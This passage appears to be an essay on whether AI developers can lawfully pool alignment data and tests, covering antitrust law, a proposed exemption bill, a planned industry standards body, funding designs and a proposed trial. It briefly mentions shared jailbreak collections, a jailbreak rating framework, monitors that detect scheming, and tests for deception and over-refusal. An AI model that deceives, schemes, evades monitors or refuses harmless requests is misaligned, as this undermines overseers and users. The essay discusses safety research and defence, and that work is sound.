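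It even gives them a reason not to publish some of it. A public dataset of a leading model's answers, with labels showing which are better, would give imitators part of what they now try to extract. Meserole said that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut this lead to between four and six months. A company that believes this will see a competitive risk in every answer it publishes, even when the attached label has no commercial value. It could reduce the risk by sharing prompts and rubrics without the answers.

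### What American competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal per se, which means no justification can make them legal. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

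Courts do not automatically count safety as a benefit in antitrust cases. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, rejecting its defence that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. One of the unnamed specialists whose opinions are collected in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason not to let safety offset harm to competition. A better argument for pooling tests or data is that it makes research cheaper and models better, which courts do count as benefits.

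The National Cooperative Research and Production Act further protects joint research by guaranteeing that courts will apply the rule of reason and by limiting damages to the actual loss for ventures that notify the authorities. If a pool unlawfully cost a rival $10 million, its members would owe $10 million instead of the usual $30 million. Nearly everything a feedback pool does fits the act's definition of a joint venture, which Felstead points out is broad enough to include experiments, testing prototypes, and collecting and exchanging research information.

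Just Security objects that this route rarely helps with AI, because researchers need to warn one another quickly and have no formal contract to notify. This is a good objection for newly discovered attacks, but it matters much less for a pool, whose members would need a contract anyway to settle who pays, who gets access and what stays confidential.

Felstead's hard case is an agreement among the leading developers to tell one another when a model fails a safety threshold, and then to all stop developing models of that type until they have dealt with the risk. Such a pause may be very useful, but it limits what the companies produce, and courts regard limits on output as a classic restraint of trade. The research act excludes such agreements, so Felstead suggests that Congress amend it. Joint work on data is an easier case because every member can still release models whenever it likes.

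A badly designed pool could still break the law. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of using an agreement on joint research into pollution controls to delay those controls. Under the alleged agreement, no company would gain an advantage by fitting the equipment early or have to pay for it. The companies settled without admitting guilt. An alignment pool would run a similar risk if its members agreed, even informally, not to look for faults beyond those the shared tests cover.

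Joint buying is another risk. Members could lawfully commission labels together, but if they agreed on a maximum rate for doctors or lawyers who do the labelling, the authorities would probably treat it like price-fixing. Members could also learn what the others plan to sell from shared labeller instructions. Sharing only the definitions in those instructions, and not the product priorities, would reduce both the legal and the commercial risk.

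In 2000, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024 because they thought them outdated. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not normally challenge. One covered joint research if at least three other independent organizations were able and likely to do similar work. Because only a handful of companies are at the frontier, a pool of two or three might have qualified, but a pool of all the leaders would not have. The agencies have since asked for comments on a replacement, but by August 2026 they had issued no guidance on AI.

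### Whether the law is what stops them

Felstead worries that legal uncertainty alone can prevent lawful cooperation, because a cautious company may abandon a project that it would have successfully defended in court. A Just Security article reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' concerns as a central reason for not cooperating more. Its writers had drafted a proposal for an exemption, so they have an interest in this explanation.

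OpenAI took a different view in September 2026. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver and had been talking with Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

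Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked for permission under competition law to coordinate a slower pace of development. The two positions are compatible, because agreeing on safety standards carries much less legal risk than agreeing to slow down. Lehane's remark also doesn't refute Felstead's point about deterrence, because a company's lawyers can still tell its researchers not to call their counterparts at Google even when its policy chief says in public that no waiver is needed.

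Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements, so it doesn't apply to a company that publishes its own data without consulting anyone, as Anthropic did with HH-RLHF. OpenAI could likewise republish the InstructGPT instructions, or release its current ones, without a rival's consent. Developers still publish very little recent human feedback, which suggests that commercial secrecy and contracts hold back more of it than competition law does. Competition law probably matters more for joint tests of unreleased models, which require an agreement.

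### The proposed exemption

In July 2026 U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) to remove some of the uncertainty. It would let companies exchange information or assistance about a list of AI security risks, and it defines assistance to include data and software. The bill doesn't mention preference data or reward models, but its list of risks suggests how it might apply to them.

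| Shared material | Risk on the bill's list | Likely to be exempt? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests for deception | People losing the ability to oversee an AI system | Yes |
| Labels and detectors for weapons requests | Help with making weapons | Yes, if members use them only for security |
| Tests for flattery or invented references | None | No |
| Expert coding comparisons | None | No |

The exemption requires that security be the exclusive purpose, with no more than an insubstantial part of the activity serving any other. The company has to prove this if sued, and recipients need internal controls to limit other uses of the material. A mixed dataset such as HH-RLHF, which is also used to make assistants more helpful, would almost certainly fail. Even refusal labels might not qualify, because a developer trains on them together with the other data that goes into a commercial product. Courts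 would continue to judge the sharing of material outside the exemption under the ordinary rules, so failing to qualify would not in itself make it illegal.

The bill also covers agreed delays, if companies notify the Department of Justice first. Most of the opposition is to that provision, although the same bill also covers data sharing, which is easier to defend. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Senator Adam Schiff's office, 2026) lists Google among the supporters and quotes one of its executives welcoming clear rules for collaborating on benchmarks.

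Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. Claims Journal wrote in September that any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

The Trump administration has been hostile to broader requests. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. As a commissioner in 2024, he voted against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* covers a request by AI companies for permission to slow development together.

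Most of the experts that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One of them warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. They were asked about slowing the release of new capabilities, so they would probably be more relaxed about sharing tests than their answers suggest. Just Security notes that companies can learn from guidance what federal agencies intend to do, but they could still face private lawsuits or claims under state law.

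### European law

European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit and leave enough competition. Felstead quotes EU guidance that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". A company with many expert labels and one with good tests for deception would fit that description better than two companies with nearly identical coding comparisons.

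The EU automatically exempts joint research by competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%, provided that all partners get full access to the results. A pool of university groups and small developers could easily qualify. A pool that included the leading American companies might exceed the limit, and its members would then have to assess for themselves whether the general exemption applied. A pool that gave smaller members only part of the material might also fail the access condition.

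### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning their own standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organization, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan based on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration.

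The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. It would also define how developers should carry out the safety promises they have made, according to Li Jia (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese news report. The planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself or leave them to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already runs some. They had not settled its enforcement powers either.

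Meta and many open-model developers were expected to be outside the first round of evaluations, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers who have no part in writing its rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with all three, but the worry is reasonable. A required test costs a small developer a larger share of its budget, and three companies writing the questions are likely to focus on faults they already know about.

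Open access to the standards and practice questions would answer part of this criticism, but it would not settle who decides which models need testing. That decision could matter more to a small company than the content of the tests.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said in September that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Published accounts still describe a plan, with candidates for the top jobs but no confirmed members or rules. None mentions preference data or reward models. Only the tests in a feedback pool clearly fall within the authority's proposed work, but the plan is for common standards, which developers could meet without showing one another any private test questions.

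Companies might show auditors more than they show rivals. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An auditor could then compare a model's behaviour with the instructions its labellers received, without revealing those instructions to a competitor. Each company could arrange this alone, so it would not need an exemption from competition law.

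## Ways to fund and run a shared pool

Developers and governments could lawfully set up most kinds of shared pool. They would have to decide who pays for the pool, who may use it and what happens to those who use it without contributing. Four designs differ on these points.

| Design | Who pays | Who may use the result | How it handles free-riding | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
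| A public funder buys data and publishes them | Taxpayers and donors | Anyone | Accepts it, since wide use is the aim | Funding stops and the data go stale |
| Members pool their own material | Members, through fees and contributions | Members | Suspends members that don't contribute | Members hand over whatever they value least |
| Members jointly train a reward model on private data | The members taking part | The same members | Gives the model only to participants | Nobody can trace a bad contribution |
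| A neutral host keeps hidden tests | Governments or developers | Developers get scores, and the public can read them | Runs every test itself | Questions leak, or the host depends on the companies it tests |

### Public and charitable money

The UK AI Security Institute already pays for alignment research with public and private money. It launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and by February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* says recipients can also get cloud computing.

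The Alignment Project funds research rather than data. Its 2025 call for applications, also titled *The Alignment Project*, asks for ways to stop AI systems from attempting or carrying out dangerous actions. A public funder could also contract for expert reference answers or tests of rare failures, and pay only if the supplier publishes the result.

The institute may already hold some of the scarcest data, expert judgements of research proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the Alignment Project's shortlisted proposals in depth. Pairing each of the 60 winning proposals with each of the 41 unsuccessful ones gives 2,460 comparisons, compared with 92 in the TASTE benchmark. Each proposal appears in dozens of pairs, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than 2,460 independent ones would be. A panel may also reject a good idea because of its budget. Applicants would have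 to agree to share their proposals, since unpublished ones would reveal their plans, but the institute could easily ask for consent on its next application form.

Public funding can be irregular. In February the institute said that the next round would open in the summer, but it now says on its website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. It still expects to offer other academic grants. Such a gap doesn't harm a finished research project, but preference labels may go out of date during it.

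Donors have paid for shared tools as well. The nonprofit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) began in February 2025 with $28.5 million in money and in-kind contributions from its founding partners, as it reported after its first 100 days. Its software helps online platforms deal with abuse. Its Osprey tool applies a platform's rules to activity as it happens, and its Coop tool organizes the work of human reviewers. According to ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*, Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use Osprey, which handles more than 50 million events a day.

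ROOST also distributes detection models from companies such as Roblox and Mistral. According to ROOST, PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, takes a platform's own policy as input and scores content against several categories at once. Platforms with different rules can therefore share one model. A reward model that took each developer's labelling instructions as input would work similarly, although judging which of two good answers is better is harder than spotting a broken rule.

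Safety tools win few customers, so companies have little to lose by giving them away. Even so, ROOST (2025) found in its first-year review that some of the most urgently needed open tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable. It has since released Coop 1.0 for child safety, and in November 2026 it began studying how accurately tools detect child sexual abuse material.

### A pool that members pay into

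The Frontier Model Forum, through which rivals already exchange data on suspected copying, is the closest existing example of a members' pool. Six companies sit on its board, and members' fees fund it. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the second. Split equally among six companies, $3 million is $500,000 each, about the price of one small labelling contract. The whole budget pays for an office through which companies exchange information, but not for much data collection.

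In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update*, published early in 2026, reported that they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, among other things. The update gives no quantities, so the exchange may be small or one-sided. It also reports that the Forum has used the exchange to develop guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity prompts that have both harmless and harmful uses, along with evaluation datasets. The guidance resembles a common set of labeller instructions for borderline refusals, which rivals might have been expected to keep private.

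The Frontier Model Forum has since released a shared standard for judging jailbreaks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four scores, which measure how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Companies can compare ratings without showing one another the jailbreaks.

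Sharing under the 2025 agreement is voluntary, so a member could read everything without contributing. A stricter pool might require each member to supply 200 new test questions and 5,000 labelled comparisons a year, and suspend any that fell short. Members would then be tempted to meet the quota with easy questions and old labels. To discourage this, the operator could have other members check a random sample and count only the records that pass. Non-members would still get nothing. The Forum plans to try sharing with them, but will start with other leading AI companies rather than universities.

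Outsiders have benefited more from the AI Safety Fund, a separate $12 million fund financed by the Forum's four founding members and several philanthropists. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients and then more than $5.2 million to another 11, chosen from over 100 proposals. One grant went to Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming.

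An earlier grant helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions measure whether a model can help someone troubleshoot lab work on viruses. The questions are available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Another grantee wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons but held them back for a review of whether releasing them would be dangerous. Less than $3 million of the fund remains, and the Forum intends to spend it on narrow, urgent problems. The fund has shown that rivals will pay outsiders to write tests they can all use, but it has no regular income to keep those tests current.

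### A reward model trained on private data

Apheris runs a federated network in which nine drug companies train models jointly. Members choose which projects to join, and to address free-riding, only those that take part in a project receive its model. Contracts separate what each company brought from what the group made. AI developers could copy these terms for a joint reward model and share the cost of computing and a neutral operator.

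The terms don't stop a company from contributing poor data and receiving the same model as everyone else. Careful vetting helps, as with Lilly's TuneLab, but labels that work well for one AI developer may still make a joint model worse. A project called FAITE may be a better guide than the protein work. Amsen describes it as a pilot by five drug companies to train jointly on data about antibodies and other biological drugs, which companies often measure under different conditions and record in different formats. Preference labels have the same problem, so it would be encouraging if FAITE succeeded.

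### A host for hidden tests

Free-riding is a smaller problem for hidden tests because a developer can't take one without going through the host. Customers and regulators can read the scores without paying, but the scores are published for them to use.

The UK AI Security Institute could host the pool. It has three years' experience of testing leading models, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. However, OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money for the institute's Alignment Project, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support the fund. The conflict of interest is mild because the grants go to outside researchers, but a smaller competitor could reasonably ask the institute to pay for its testing from a separate budget.

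The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is another candidate, but it has a more serious conflict of interest because three of the companies it would judge are setting it up. Stan reports that Bill Gates has called self-regulation insufficient for AI. How a host is paid matters as much as who owns it, since a host that earns a fee for each test has a reason to please the developers that order them. Developers could instead commit to paying a fixed fee for several years, whatever their scores.

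A host can also close. The Meridian Institute ran the AI Safety Fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took over the fund. Such a handover does little harm to a grant programme, but with a collection of hidden tests it would give the questions to the developers' own organization. The host's founding contract should therefore name a successor with no ties to developers.

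### What a contribution is worth

Contributors can disagree about money even when they all want a pool, because some bring data that nobody else has and others bring copies of what is already there. The Shapley value, which pays each contributor the average of what it adds over all orders of joining, also deals with this overlap:

payment to i = average of [v(earlier members and i) − v(earlier members)]

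Here v is the value of the data that a group holds.

Suppose developers A, B and C each hold data worth $9 million. A and B bought much the same coding comparisons, so their data are worth only $12 million together. C's medical comparisons overlap with neither, so the whole pool is worth $21 million. The table shows what each developer adds, in millions of dollars.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
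| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| A, C, B | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 9 |

If all three paid equal fees and got equal credit for their data, the pool would value each contribution at $7 million. A and B would each get $1 million too much, and C would get $2 million too little. C would then be the one with a reason to leave, and the pool would lose data that A and B don't have.

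Training a model for every combination of members soon becomes too expensive. With 20 members, even sampling 50 random orders in which they could join would take up to 1,000 training runs, and each run would involve training a reward model and then a policy.

Another method needs fewer runs. It removes one member at a time and pays that member the value the pool loses. With 20 members this takes 21 runs, but it underpays members whose data overlaps. A and B would each get only $3 million, because the other's data would cover most of the loss. If their data were identical, neither would get anything, even though the pool would lose $9 million if both left.

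Members can also game the Shapley value. Suppose A enrols a subsidiary with a copy of its data. The pool is still worth $21 million, but averaged over the 24 orders in which the four members could join, A and its subsidiary get $3.5 million each. Their combined payment is $7 million, up from the $6 million A would get alone, and B's payment falls to $5 million. The operator can search for exact copies, but A could have a language model reword them. A member that knows which test determines the payments can also choose data that raise the score on that test and help with little else.

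A pool could avoid most of this by commissioning new data. It would give each member different prompts to label, pay a published price for every record that passes inspection, and raise the price for subjects it lacks data on. The Forum's ratings could help set a price for jailbreaks, as long as someone other than the finder rated them.

### Keeping the pool current

Keeping a shared dataset current is harder than buying the first version. Relabelling 100,000 comparisons twice a year at $10 each would cost $2 million, or two-thirds of the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in its 2025 financial year. The operator can save money by keeping the prompts, having each new model answer them, and paying people only to label cases where AI judges disagree or the right answer depends on a company's instructions.

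Each batch of labellers should also re-judge a few hundred old pairs. If their verdicts match the earlier ones, a change in the rest of their labels probably comes from the new answers. If not, the labellers or their instructions have changed, and merging the batches would combine labels made to different standards.

Someone using the pool a year later needs to know exactly which records a reward model was trained on. Software projects use numbered versions for this, as ROOST does for Osprey, and the Forum has labelled its jailbreak framework version 1.0 and is taking comments on it until December 21, 2026. A pool would need version numbers for both its labels and the instructions labellers followed. Besides the provenance details that help trace bad labels, each record should include the date and the labeller's languages and relevant qualifications. The operator can keep labellers' names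 in a separate file and release details such as nationality only for groups so large that individuals can't be identified.

The operator will eventually have to withdraw data, perhaps because a vendor faked labels or a labeller withdrew consent. In a members' pool, the contract can require everyone to delete the records within 30 days and list the models they trained on them. A public funder can only publish a corrected version and a list of bad records, since people who downloaded the data will keep their old copies. Deleting records doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, so developers would have to test the affected models for the fault and retrain them if they found it.

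### A trial

Several developers could test whether pooling is worth the effort by training the same models with and without the shared pool. The drug companies' protein project made a similar comparison between its joint model and models that single companies had trained. But that comparison doesn't show whether each company would have done as well by spending the same effort on more data of its own.

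Each developer in the trial would therefore train four versions of one model, from the same starting point and with the same computing power:

1. With its own data and tests.
2. With shared labels added.
3. With shared practice tests added, but no shared labels.
4. With extra data of its own choice, costing as much as its share of the pool's labels.

A neutral host would write the hidden tests after the pool had closed to new data. The tests should cover deception, flattery, invented references and dangerous requests, as well as harmless requests, to catch over-refusal. New labellers would compare the versions on tone and borderline questions under each developer's own instructions.

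The trial would need more participants than the handful of companies at the frontier. If the benefit of shared labels varies between developers with a standard deviation of four points out of 100, the 95% margin of error on the average benefit is about 3.3 points with eight developers and 1.9 points with twenty. A gain like MELLODDY's might be only two points, so a trial of eight could easily miss it. Most of the twenty would have to be universities and small companies, which is acceptable if the trial reports their results separately, since newcomers probably gain most from extra labels.

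The case for pooling would be strongest if models trained on shared labels beat those trained on the extra private data by a margin agreed in advance, without refusing more harmless requests, and if the gain appeared again when developers repeated the trial on their next models. If the extra private data worked as well, developers would have little reason to accept the legal and commercial trouble of sharing labels. A gain on the practice tests that disappeared on the hidden ones would also count against pooling, because it would mean developers had tuned their models to the practice tests.

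Average scores could also hide weaknesses that the pool causes models to share. If two companies' models each fail 10% of the hidden questions independently, both will fail about 1% of them. Real models overlap more than that because some questions are hard for all of them. If shared labels raised the overlap from 3% to 6% while each model still failed 10%, the models would have more weaknesses in common, but their average scores would stay the same.

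Mixed results would help in choosing a design. If only universities and small companies gained, a public funder would make more sense than a members' pool that excluded them. If practice tests helped and labels didn't, the money should go to tests.

Such a trial measures only how models behave. To test whether the pool speeds up research, someone could repeat Anthropic's experiment in which teams of AI agents fixed ten known faults, and give half of the teams access to the pool. Assigning three teams with access and three without to each fault would cost about $57,600, at about $960 a team, plus the cost of graphics processors. A single grant from the Alignment Project could cover this. The researchers would compare how many hours the two groups took to reach a fixed score on hidden tests.
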